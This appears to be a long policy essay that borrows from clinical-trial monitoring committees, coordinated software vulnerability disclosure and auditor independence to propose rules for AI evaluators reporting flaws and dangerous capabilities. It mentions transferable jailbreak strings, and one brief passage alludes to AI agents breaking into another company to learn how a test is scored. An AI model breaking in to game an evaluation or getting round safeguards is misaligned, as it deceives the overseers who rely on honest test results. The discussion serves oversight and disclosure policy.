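The FDA's proposed revision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), would replace the 2006 guidance. In July 2026, the FDA's website still listed the revision as neither final nor in effect. Both documents are advisory, except where they cite existing regulations.

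### The charter

A committee works under a charter, a set of written rules agreed with the sponsor. Either side may write the first draft. Under the FDA draft, the charter should be in place before any interim analysis and ideally before the first patient enrols. CTTI, an American partnership that works to improve trials, wants the sponsor and committee to agree on it before enrolment. If they wrote the rules after someone had seen the data, critics could suspect that the data had shaped the rules.

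DAMOCLES, a British research group, produced a widely available template, DAMOCLES's *Charter for DMCs*, after surveying trials and interviewing experienced committee members. These are its main clauses, with the FDA's advice where it adds something:

| Clause | Usual terms |
|---|---|
| Membership | A small group with at least one clinician from the field and one statistician. The 2006 FDA guidance accepts as few as three members. |
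| Conflicts of interest | Members declare shares, consulting work, competing products, and any emotional or intellectual stake in the treatment. The FDA draft also rules out continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from pay for committee work. |
| Confidentiality | Members may not share confidential information with anyone outside the committee, including the trial's lead investigator. |
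| Voting | The committee tries to reach a unanimous view and votes only if it can't. Its report normally leaves out the details of the vote. |
| Disagreement | The charter states which body prevails or how to settle the dispute. In the DAMOCLES example, the two sides meet under a chair who is an outside expert or a senior member of the trials office. |

The template's voting clause requires the vote split to be kept secret as well as the data, because a sponsor who learned that the committee had voted three to two to continue could guess that the results were close to an important threshold.

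The disagreement clause is the weakest. It is written as if the dispute will stay among the people responsible for the trial, and it doesn't explain what members should do if the sponsor ignores their warning. The confidentiality clause forbids them to tell anyone else. Even the joint meeting has a drawback, because the committee will often have to reveal confidential data there to explain its concern.

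Outsiders rarely get to read a data monitoring committee's charter. *Bringing data monitoring committee charters into the sunlight* (2023), a short article in a trials journal, argues for publishing these charters. Publication would let readers of a trial's results check whether the committee had followed its own rules.

### From the closed report to the regulator

When an interim analysis is due, a statistician prepares a report in two parts. The open part, which the sponsor may read, covers matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data. The closed part compares outcomes by treatment group, and only the committee and the statistician see it. Statisticians often label the groups A and B and send members the key separately, so that a lost report reveals less. The 2006 FDA guidance recommends that members have the key, because they can't weigh a drug's benefits against its harms without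 knowing which group took it.

The statistician has to be independent and also know the trial well, and it is hard to be both. The FDA prefers someone outside the sponsor who plays no part in managing the trial. Under the DAMOCLES template, the trial's own statistician produces or oversees the report and joins the committee's discussion. The FDA acknowledges that this arrangement has mostly worked well, but it becomes awkward if the managers want to change the trial and one of them already knows the results.

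The committee meets in an open session and then a closed one. The sponsor, the investigators and FDA staff can attend the open session, but they leave before the members and the statistician discuss the comparison in the closed session. The committee may then call the sponsor back to hear its recommendation.

Most recommendations are a single sentence advising the sponsor to continue the trial as designed. The committee can also advise the sponsor to stop the trial, suspend enrolment, lower a dose or warn the participants of a new risk. It should then give its reasons and the minimum data the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor can reject the advice.

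Other bodies learn about the recommendation indirectly. The investigators or the sponsor pass important new information to the ethics boards that approve research at each hospital. The sponsor must investigate whether a safety recommendation points to a serious, unexpected side effect and, if it does, report the side effect to the FDA. It must also tell the agency promptly if it ends a trial over safety. The FDA asks sponsors to report all other safety recommendations, but doesn't require it.

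FDA staff usually don't see interim results, because they may have to approve changes to the trial and don't want the results to sway them. If the agency has urgent safety information for the committee, it can ask the sponsor to arrange a meeting. After the trial, it can request the committee's minutes and the data behind each interim analysis.

In an ordinary commercial trial, the committee does not report directly to the government. American state laws on AI incidents leave evaluators in a similar position, since they also make the company responsible for reporting. But a drug company that hid a committee's warning would take a much greater risk than an AI developer that hid an evaluator's, because it can't sell the drug without the FDA's approval, and the agency can read the committee's records before it decides.

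### Why early evidence must be stronger

Each look at the data gives a committee another opportunity to mistake random variation for a real effect. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups with a z score, which is the difference divided by the size that chance alone would typically produce. With a single test at the end of a trial, the usual threshold is 1.96, which a useless drug would pass in either direction about 5% of the time. If the committee applied that threshold at five evenly spaced looks, a useless drug would pass at least once about 14% of the time.

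Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979. Their boundaries keep the overall risk at 5% by making the early thresholds much higher than the later ones:

| Look | Share of the data | z score needed | Chance of such a result from a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | About 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | About 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | About 1 in 44 |
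| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | About 1 in 24 |

All five thresholds in the table come from one rule. Each fifth of the data can be treated as adding some amount to a running total of evidence. If the drug is useless, these amounts are pure chance, with a standard deviation of 1. After *k* fifths, the total then has a standard deviation of √*k*, so the z score is the total divided by √*k*. O'Brien and Fleming require the total to reach 4.56 at every look, so the thresholds are 4.56 divided by √1, √2, √3, √4 and √5, apart from rounding.

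At the first look, with a fifth of the patients, the total evidence for the drug must already match what would just suffice at the end. The average benefit per patient must therefore appear five times as large as it would need to be at the end. This strict threshold is sensible because early estimates swing widely and stopping is hard to undo, since few patients will agree to a placebo once a sponsor has announced that a drug works. If the trial runs its full course, the method makes success only slightly harder, because the last threshold is just above 1.96.

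Suppose the second interim analysis gives a z score of 3.0. That would be impressive in a single test, and a sponsor that saw it would be tempted to tell investors. The committee keeps the result confidential because it agreed beforehand that 3.0 would not be enough to stop the trial early, so its members don't have to debate how impressive the result is.

The boundaries are not binding, so the committee can recommend continuing after the drug crosses one, for instance because a possible side effect needs more study. Stopping for benefit before the drug crosses a boundary is worse, since the 5% guarantee no longer holds. DAMOCLES recommends that the committee record its reasons whenever it disregards a guideline.

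The FDA considers it normal to stop a trial on weaker evidence that a drug harms people than it would require to conclude that the drug helps them.

### AstraZeneca's US vaccine trial

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a large trial, mostly in the United States. BioSpace's *U.S. Officials* reported that the analysis covered 32,449 participants, 141 of whom had fallen ill. The company also said the trial's safety monitors had found no serious side effects. This was welcome news because numerous countries had briefly suspended the vaccine the week before over fears about rare blood clots (OPB, 2021).

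The monitoring board objected that night in a letter to the company and to federal officials. The NIH had appointed its 11 statisticians, infectious-disease doctors and ethicists to oversee trials of all the major coronavirus vaccines with federal support. The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* reports that they had seen the full data before AstraZeneca had. Fortune (2021) quotes their complaint that the company had released the figure "most favorable for the study" when more recent and complete data existed. Becker's Hospital Review's *AstraZeneca misrepresented COVID-19 vaccine data, oversight panel says* reports that the board used those data to put efficacy at 69% to 74%. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2021) gives the upper figure as 75%.

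The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that received the letter, issued a public statement soon after midnight, which Nordic Life Science reproduces in *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*. NIAID disclosed that the board had notified it, AstraZeneca and BARDA, the federal agency that pays for emergency medicines. It said AstraZeneca might have used outdated information and urged the company to work with the board and publish current figures quickly. The Washington Post then obtained the letter.

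AstraZeneca replied on Tuesday that the 79% came from a pre-planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. It had also made a preliminary check of the main analysis and found the results consistent with the interim ones, according to HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021). By Thursday it had published the main analysis, which put efficacy at 76% based on 190 cases. The final paper, in the New England Journal of Medicine that September, reported 74%.

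Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, defended the statement in an interview with STAT, a medical news site, which IFLScience quoted. He argued that people could have accused the institute of a cover-up if it had kept silent. AstraZeneca's announcement strengthens this defence because it had cited the board's view of the vaccine's safety, so readers could easily have assumed that the board also endorsed the 79% figure. By Monday night that figure was already public, and a private correction would have left doctors and foreign regulators relying on it in the meantime.

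NIAID's public statement is also open to serious criticism. Boards and companies normally argue in private, which helps both to be frank. NIAID told the public that the number might be wrong without supplying a better one, when many people were already nervous about the vaccine. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Oversight Board Questions AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) called it a "surprise public rebuke" that cast doubt on the vaccine's American launch. The corrected figure differed by three percentage points, well within the statistical uncertainty, and experts still thought the vaccine was good. NIAID could have given the company two days to publish the newer figures and spoken publicly only if the company refused.

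NIAID was probably right to speak, since the company had already published its own figure. It could have done less harm by saying in the same statement that the vaccine still appeared to work well. The United States never authorised the vaccine, but that doesn't show how much damage the dispute did, because the country soon had plenty of other vaccines.

Stopping boundaries could not have prevented the dispute, because AstraZeneca had planned its analysis in advance and the disagreement was over which data it should announce afterwards. The DAMOCLES template suggests that a committee may want to comment on publications before the researchers submit them, but doesn't mention press releases. A clause giving the board a day to check any public claim about the results might have resolved the dispute before Monday.

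### What AI evaluators can borrow

AI evaluators could adopt the charter almost unchanged. An evaluator and a developer that agree before testing on what counts as a serious finding, and who will hear about it, can't later change the rules to suit an awkward result. The conflict-of-interest clause would be harder to adopt. The FDA draft would let the lab under test pay for the evaluation but would bar other continuing financial ties between the two. Accenture, which also helps businesses adopt Claude, would probably not qualify. Evaluators that work for several competing labs are a harder case, because the draft bars financial ties to a sponsor's direct competitors but leaves each charter to decide how to treat members who also serve on committees for competing products.

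The two-part report is also useful for AI evaluation, but the closed part needs different readers. In a trial, the sponsor cannot see the closed part. An AI developer already has the model and usually the logs, so the closed part would hold details too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and the developer's board and a named official could read it. Developers' redactions already produce a similar split, but the developer often chooses what to cut after reading the draft.

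Setting thresholds in advance would help an evaluator decide when to alert the government. The charter might require the evaluator to notify an official within a day if a model completes more than half of an agreed set of dangerous biological tasks. The specific O'Brien-Fleming thresholds would be a poor guide, because they are designed to prevent researchers from announcing a benefit too soon. A dangerous capability is more like a side effect, for which the FDA accepts weaker evidence. An evaluator should be willing to warn privately on uncertain evidence, and can keep the strict standard for public conclusions.

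The stopping boundaries are a better model for claims that an AI system is safe. A developer that retests a system after every small change and publishes the first passing score gives itself several chances to pass by luck, like a monitoring committee that applies the usual significance threshold of 1.96 at every look at the interim data. The developer could instead commit in advance to a number of tests and report all of them.

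Unlike most committees, AstraZeneca's board could also send its letter directly to two government agencies, NIAID and BARDA, because the government had appointed the board and supported the trial. A private AI evaluator would need its contract with the developer to name an official it may contact without asking permission each time.

Much else about trials doesn't fit AI. Few evaluations are randomised, apart from some uplift studies. A test may not need a comparison group, since a working attack written by a model is enough to show that the model can write one. But oversight doesn't require randomisation. CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy* explains that in November 2026 the NIH proposed extending its monitoring policy from trials to all the clinical research it supports, with more oversight for riskier studies. Nearly two-thirds of that research doesn't involve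 trials.

A trial also usually has one main endpoint, while an AI evaluator looks for many kinds of danger, including some nobody has thought of. Before July 2026, few people would have written a threshold for agents that break into another company to learn how a test is scored. A charter for AI evaluation therefore needs a general clause that lets the evaluator report any serious unexpected finding.

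The largest difference from clinical trials is that an AI developer can't be kept blind to the raw data, because it trained the model and can run most of the tests itself. The evaluator can still hide its test questions, which stops the developer from training the model to pass them. Governments also have no good reason to copy the FDA's practice of staying blind to interim results. FDA staff do this so that they can judge changes to a trial fairly, but an official who might have to respond to a dangerous model needs the evidence early.

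The FDA draft says a committee may be of little use in a trial that will finish quickly, but suggests building in pauses, for example before raising the dose. AI evaluations are often short too, so a developer could pause before giving a model to more users or connecting it to more powerful tools, and wait for the evaluator's report.

If an unexpected safety problem appears in one of two closely related trials, the committees overseeing them may consider sharing confidential data, but the 2006 FDA guidance expects them to get both sponsors' express consent first. AI evaluators that work for several developers will often face a similar situation, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may well defeat another's. They could ask every developer to consent in advance, to avoid negotiating while the second model remains exposed.

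## How software vulnerability rules set the date of disclosure

A trick that defeats the safeguards of several AI models is much like a flaw in software that many companies use. Security researchers have argued for decades about whom to tell of such flaws, and when. Most now practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor (the company or project that makes the product) privately and publishes later, usually by a set deadline. A deadline lets the finder publish without the vendor's consent, whereas a sponsor can reject a monitoring committee's advice.

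Around 2000, many researchers suspected that the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of software flaws, shared what it knew only with vendors. One security specialist quoted in Government Technology called this a "constant belief". SecurityFocus, by contrast, published flaws immediately, often with working attack code, while people were still trying to reach the vendor. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) took a middle course and said it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving them, whether or not a fix existed.

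### From private report to publication

The finder first works out who can fix the flaw and sends them a private report with the steps to reproduce it. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal effect of any non-disclosure agreement before reporting. This advice is especially important for AI evaluators because they usually have to sign such agreements.

The vendor then confirms the flaw, writes a fix and tests it. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, but it doesn't set a deadline for the fix. Any deadline has to come from the finder or from a coordinator, an outside body that manages communication between the finder and the vendor.

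Finders turn to a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, when a vendor doesn't answer or when several vendors share a flaw. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to contact the vendor. They may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets them tell anyone they trust who can help with the solution, which often includes vendors whose own products are unaffected. A finder who can't reach the vendor may instead publish the flaw. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that vendors often become easier to reach after this happens to them.

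Finally, the finder or coordinator publishes. CERT/CC warns vendors before it publishes, and if a vendor disagrees with its assessment, CERT/CC posts the vendor's statement with its own. AI evaluators could offer developers the same right of reply, which would address developers' fear of unfair criticism without giving them control over the evaluator's text.

### The current deadlines

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known disclosure deadline. From 2021, if a flaw was fixed within the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users could install the fix. The team dropped this "90+30" rule on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would now publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not it had been fixed, and would cut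 the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter disclosure periods for the flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security company VulnCheck allows more time but gives no extensions, and it refuses to join any reporting programme that prohibits publication.

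| Organisation | Usual deadline | If attackers already use the flaw | Wait after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner | None stated |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, plus up to 14 if a fix was close | 7 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 7 days | None |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for severe flaws, 45 for others, plus 14 on request | 7 days, plus up to 7 | 30 days for full technical details |
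| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None; it treats a patch as publication |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure date. Silvanovich, of Project Zero, argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. But a serious flaw does more damage if attackers find it, so Anthropic's shorter deadline for severe flaws also makes sense.

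Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explained that the notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing that would help an attacker find the flaw. For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis wanted to help companies that build products from other firms' parts, such as phone makers that depend on a chip maker's fix. A bank that runs its customer service on someone else's AI model similarly depends on the model's developer to fix flaws in it.

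Anthropic can show that it held a finding on a certain date while revealing even less. It publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can practically recover the description from the hash. Once the company releases the description, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. An AI evaluator could publish a hash of its warning before a model's launch to prove later that it had written the warning in time. The hash wouldn't show that the warning was correct or that the developer had received it.

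### Why vendors respond to a deadline

A vendor that chooses its own disclosure date has little reason to hurry, because it pays for the repair while its customers bear most of the risk of delay, usually without knowing about it. A fixed date puts the vendor at risk too, because if it hasn't repaired the flaw by then, customers will learn that the flaw exists and is still open.

Before they adopted deadlines, Project Zero's researchers had let vendors set the disclosure date for more than a decade (Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The results were much better with deadlines. Between February 2015 and July 2025, 1,927 of the team's reports had a 90-day deadline with a possible 14-day extension. Vendors fixed 1,629 of these flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. The team published the remaining 60, or 3.1%, without a fix. One vendor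 responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

These are the team's own figures, and vendors may also have become faster for other reasons. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. But in an independent 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that publishing a flaw made the vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

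Deadlines work less well when the recipient can't keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and knew of patches for only 629 of the flaws, about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, and some may have been false alarms, so this rate isn't directly comparable with Project Zero's record. But Anthropic admitted that it had not published some severe flaws whose 90 days had run out, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension was considerate, but a deadline that the finder often extends puts less pressure on all maintainers to patch.

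AI can help write the patches, but not yet reliably. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six serious, complex flaws under varied instructions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved, though newer models may do better.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

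Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while nobody else knows about it. Suppose the chance that someone else finds it in any given week is *p*. The chance that nobody else finds it in *w* weeks is (1 − *p*)^*w*, so the chance that someone does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*w*. Over 13 weeks, about 90 days, that chance is 49% if *p* is 5% but only 12% if *p* is 1%.

The two estimates from 2017 were even lower. RAND's 5.7% a year is about 0.1% a week, and the 15% to 20% a year from Herr, Schneier and Morris is about 0.3% to 0.4% a week. The columns below correspond roughly to deadlines of 30, 45, 60 and 90 days.

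| Rate of rediscovery | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 weeks | 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 20% a year | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 1% a week | 4% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| 5% a week | 19% | 26% | 37% | 49% |

If the old estimates of rediscovery still held, cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 would hardly matter. At a rediscovery rate of 5% a week, it would reduce the chance of rediscovery before the deadline from 49% to 19%.

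Nobody seems to have published a good weekly rediscovery rate for 2026. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising as models improve, but gives no number. VulnCheck found 18 flaws in Anthropic's public records that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, and expected more such cases as unreported findings aged.

A study by the security company Echo seems to suggest the opposite. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo had three models search the same open-source code and kept 121 potential issues after removing false alarms and repeats. Only one issue appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and the other 100 appeared in just one.

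However, a finder who keeps a flaw secret needs to know how often *anyone* else has found it, and Echo's results are less reassuring on that question. Of the models' 143 detections (100 + 2 × 20 + 3), 43, or 30%, were of issues that at least one of the other two models also found. That is a lot of overlap with only two other models, and attackers can repeat their searches as often as their resources allow. The study doesn't give a weekly rate, and *p* wouldn't stay constant anyway, since it probably jumps whenever a stronger model comes out.

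### When publication itself does harm

The formula covers only the risk of waiting. Publishing an unfixed flaw is also risky, because every attacker learns of it at once. For a rough comparison, suppose fixes take 26 weeks without a deadline and 13 weeks with one, which is close to Project Zero's experience. The chance that someone else finds a flaw before it is fixed then falls by (1 − *p*)^13 − (1 − *p*)^26. If *p* is 1%, the deadline prevents about 11 such rediscoveries for every 100 flaws, but about three of the 100 are published without a fix.

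If *p* is only 0.1% a week, the deadline prevents about one rediscovery and still exposes three unfixed flaws. The two numbers are equal when *p* is about 0.25% a week, or 12% a year, which lies between the two estimates from 2017. So if a rediscovery and the publication of an unfixed flaw do equal harm, the case for Project Zero's deadline depended on which estimate was right.

Publishing an unfixed flaw may do more harm than a rediscovery, because publication certainly reaches criminals, whereas a rediscoverer may be another honest researcher. If one such publication does as much damage as five rediscoveries, the deadline breaks even at a rediscovery rate of about 1.6% a week. Above a ratio of roughly eight to one, the deadline does more harm than good at any rate of rediscovery. Project Zero argued that the damage was small because its reports usually described one part of a longer attack,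 anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find other flaws, and a fix tended to arrive soon after a missed deadline. That argument was convincing when building an attack took weeks of expert work, but it is less convincing now that models can do much of that work.

A patch can also expose the flaw it repairs, because attackers compare the old code with the new. Project Zero set its 30-day wait on the assumption that this took them some time. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the assumptions behind the 90-day model no longer hold because of AI. Silvanovich agrees that a flaw rarely stays secret once it is patched, so waiting to disclose it leaves defenders uninformed when attackers already know. Anthropic still waits, perhaps because many users of open-source software are slow to update.

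However, attackers don't exploit every vulnerability they could. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The 1% can include only vulnerabilities whose exploitation someone noticed.

A deadline can't speed up a fix that nobody can write, and publication is then worthwhile only if users can protect themselves in some other way, such as by switching off a feature. The software rules allow extra time for difficult fixes. CERT/CC gives more time when a repair requires changing a technical standard, and Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

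Vendors raised two more objections when Project Zero consulted them about shorter deadlines. Engineers might fix a flaw because it has a deadline and leave a more dangerous one for later, and a vendor that thinks it can't meet the deadline might stop trying. Because of these objections, the team decided to shorten its deadline in stages.

### How AI models differ from ordinary software

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that repairing a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or giving it a narrower purpose. Developers also expect models to make some mistakes. A vendor learns almost nothing from one junk email that slips through a spam filter, but a reliable method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. After a repair, an attack that used to succeed nine times in ten may succeed once in a hundred, and people can reasonably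 disagree about whether the flaw is fixed. It may also come back in the next version.

Project Zero has had similar arguments with vendors about ordinary software. It still tracks repairs, but its publication date no longer depends on whether a flaw is fixed. This approach should suit AI, because an evaluator and a developer could otherwise argue for months about what a repair had achieved.

An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can change a filter for every user at once, without anyone having to install anything. If the developer has let people download the model, it can't repair their copies.

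The same weakness often affects several developers. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd-looking text that broke the safeguards of freely downloadable models and also worked on several companies' commercial chatbots. Someone who finds a flaw and tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely. Project Zero normally doesn't share reports with third parties because it has seen sharing cause leaks and slow patches. CERT/CC shares more freely, which seems better for a flaw that many companies must each fix.

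A dangerous capability isn't a bug, because a model that can help design a pathogen may be working as its developer intended when training it to be good at biology. Safeguards can limit who uses the capability, but no patch will make the knowledge harmless. "Rediscovery" here means that another developer trains a model with the same capability, and publishing the first result doesn't prevent that.

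### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer would set these out in an extended model card, which describes the model's purpose and known weaknesses. A finder submits example inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. If the developer rejects the report, for instance because the examples are unrepresentative, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine confidential data that the developer won't show the finder, which would also be a good way to settle disputes over redacted evidence.

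The card is the weak point because the developer writes it. A developer that promises little in its card will have few official flaws. Cattell and colleagues note that the card for one Mistral model, which Mistral intended for other companies to build on, was too sparse for this process. To limit the problem, they would treat any common use of a model as within its scope, even if the developer never planned for it.

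In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define flaws more broadly, as conditions that allow a violation of any explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and the number of questions on the forms ranged from 7 to 53 across the 12. A researcher whose finding affected several developers had to work out which to tell and fill in a separate form for each.

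FLARE-AI is a single open-source form for reporting flaws in AI systems. The finder first states whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could misuse the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form then produces a report that computers can read, and the finder chooses which developers, coordinators and databases receive it. Cases involving child sexual abuse material go to specialist authorities instead, because even sending the material is illegal. FLARE-AI doesn't set a publication date or prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. Its creators haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

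*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a further step, a coordination centre that sends organisations reports on the topics they subscribe to. Meta might receive every report about one of its Llama models, and a government agency might receive every report about effects on cybersecurity. The agency would then learn of a flaw without asking the developer, but it might prefer to exploit the flaw rather than have it repaired.

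These rules don't help a researcher who is afraid to report. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. They proposed that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test the company's models in good faith and follow reasonable disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would be a promise not to suspend those people's accounts, or at least to give them a proper appeal. A university or nonprofit could vouch for researchers so that the company doesn't choose who evaluates it.

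A safe harbour gives evaluators little protection if the company alone judges whether they acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had kept that power for themselves. A company can also give up only its own right to sue, and can't prevent a criminal prosecution. An evaluator under contract already has permission to test, so its main risk is breaching its confidentiality agreement, which an ordinary safe harbour wouldn't excuse.

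### What developers had adopted by 2026

By January 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had forms for reporting security flaws, and all three advised on FLARE-AI. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. But the forms still reflected traditional security. Google's reward programme covered three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Anthropic's bounty for safety flaws in its models was open by invitation only.

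Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or passed them to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share vulnerability information with one another, but outsiders can't see how much they share. An independent panel judged disputed reports at a hacking conference in 2024, but no large developer appears to have accepted such a panel for its own models.

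Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to other people's software. A separate policy governs reports that outsiders send to Anthropic, according to the company's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The agreements that METR and Apollo have described also don't mention a date after which METR or Apollo could publish a finding in full over a developer's objection. Developers could fairly accept the same kind of deadline from evaluators that they impose on volunteer programmers.

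### Which findings should have a deadline

Weak safeguards fit the software rules best because the developer can usually do something about them, other people may well find them, and delay leaves users exposed. For a model on the developer's own servers, a deadline of 30 days from the report seems reasonable, with one 14-day extension if the developer shows real progress. If people are already abusing the weakness, a deadline of seven days seems reasonable. At the deadline, the evaluator should publish which safeguard failed, how badly, and what the developer has done about it, but should leave out the attack itself while it still works on any major model. If several developers share the weakness, they should all hear about it on the same day and have the same deadline. For a model that people have downloaded, the disclosure date should depend on whether users can protect themselves.

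A false safety claim needs a much shorter deadline, because the developer only has to correct a statement. The correction gives attackers little help, so the only good reason to wait is that the evaluator may be wrong. Five working days would give the developer time to check the evidence and reply. The evaluator should immediately tell any regulator that relied on the claim. If the proof that the claim is false includes a way around an unrepaired safeguard, the evaluator can correct the claim now and keep the method private until the deadline for disclosing the safeguard's flaw.

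People whose systems or data are at risk from an incident should hear about it the same day, since every hour may matter to them. A short public notice could follow within seven days, the usual limit in software when attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability. The full account should not have a fixed deadline. METR had to go back to OpenAI twice for more data on the Hugging Face break-in, and a fixed deadline would have made its report worse.

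A fixed disclosure deadline doesn't suit dangerous capabilities, because publishing the details could help someone cause mass harm and wouldn't speed up any repair. The evaluator should tell the developer and a named government official immediately, and publish a general conclusion when the developer releases the model or gives many more people access to it. The details can stay secret for longer, but someone other than the developer should review whether to keep them secret about every 90 days, and sooner if a rival's model reaches the same capability.

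## When a financial auditor must report a client to the regulator

The law may require a financial auditor to report a client to the regulator, whereas an AI evaluator that warns an official about a developer may be breaking its contract. Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. The company pays them and gives them access to its confidential records, much as a developer does for an evaluator.

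### Why a paid auditor owes duties to others

American law requires companies with publicly traded shares to publish audited accounts. A company therefore buys an audit largely for investors' benefit, and it can't negotiate the auditor's basic duties because statutes and professional standards set them.

In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's working papers on a client's possible tax bills. The US Supreme Court refused the firm's request for the kind of protection that lawyers' papers receive. It reasoned that a lawyer acts for the client, while an auditor takes on a "public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client".

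Auditors keep most of what they learn confidential and report to the government only where the law allows or requires it. AI evaluators mostly have no such law to rely on. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can also forgo the evaluation, at least until Illinois starts requiring annual audits in 2028, whereas a listed company that went without an audit would eventually be delisted.

### The independence rules and Enron

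The international ethics code for accountants lists five threats to an auditor's independence. Several were present at Enron, a Texas energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits until it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

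| Threat | What can go wrong | At Enron | American rules against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor gains by pleasing the client | $52 million in fees, with more in prospect | No shares in the client; no fees that depend on findings; little consulting |
| Self-review | The auditor checks its own work | Andersen did internal auditing for Enron and advised on the partnerships that hid its losses | No bookkeeping, valuation, systems design or internal auditing for the client |
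| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's case | Less prominent | No legal or investment banking services for the client |
| Familiarity | The auditor grows too close to the client's staff | Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's building | Partner rotation; a cooling-off period |
| Intimidation | The client puts pressure on the auditor | Andersen took an internal critic off Enron matters after Enron complained | Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor |

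Congress added many of these rules to Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An auditor may still sell a client tax advice and some other services, but the company's audit committee, a group of directors, must approve them in advance and tell investors. Committee members may not take any fees from the company beyond their pay as directors.

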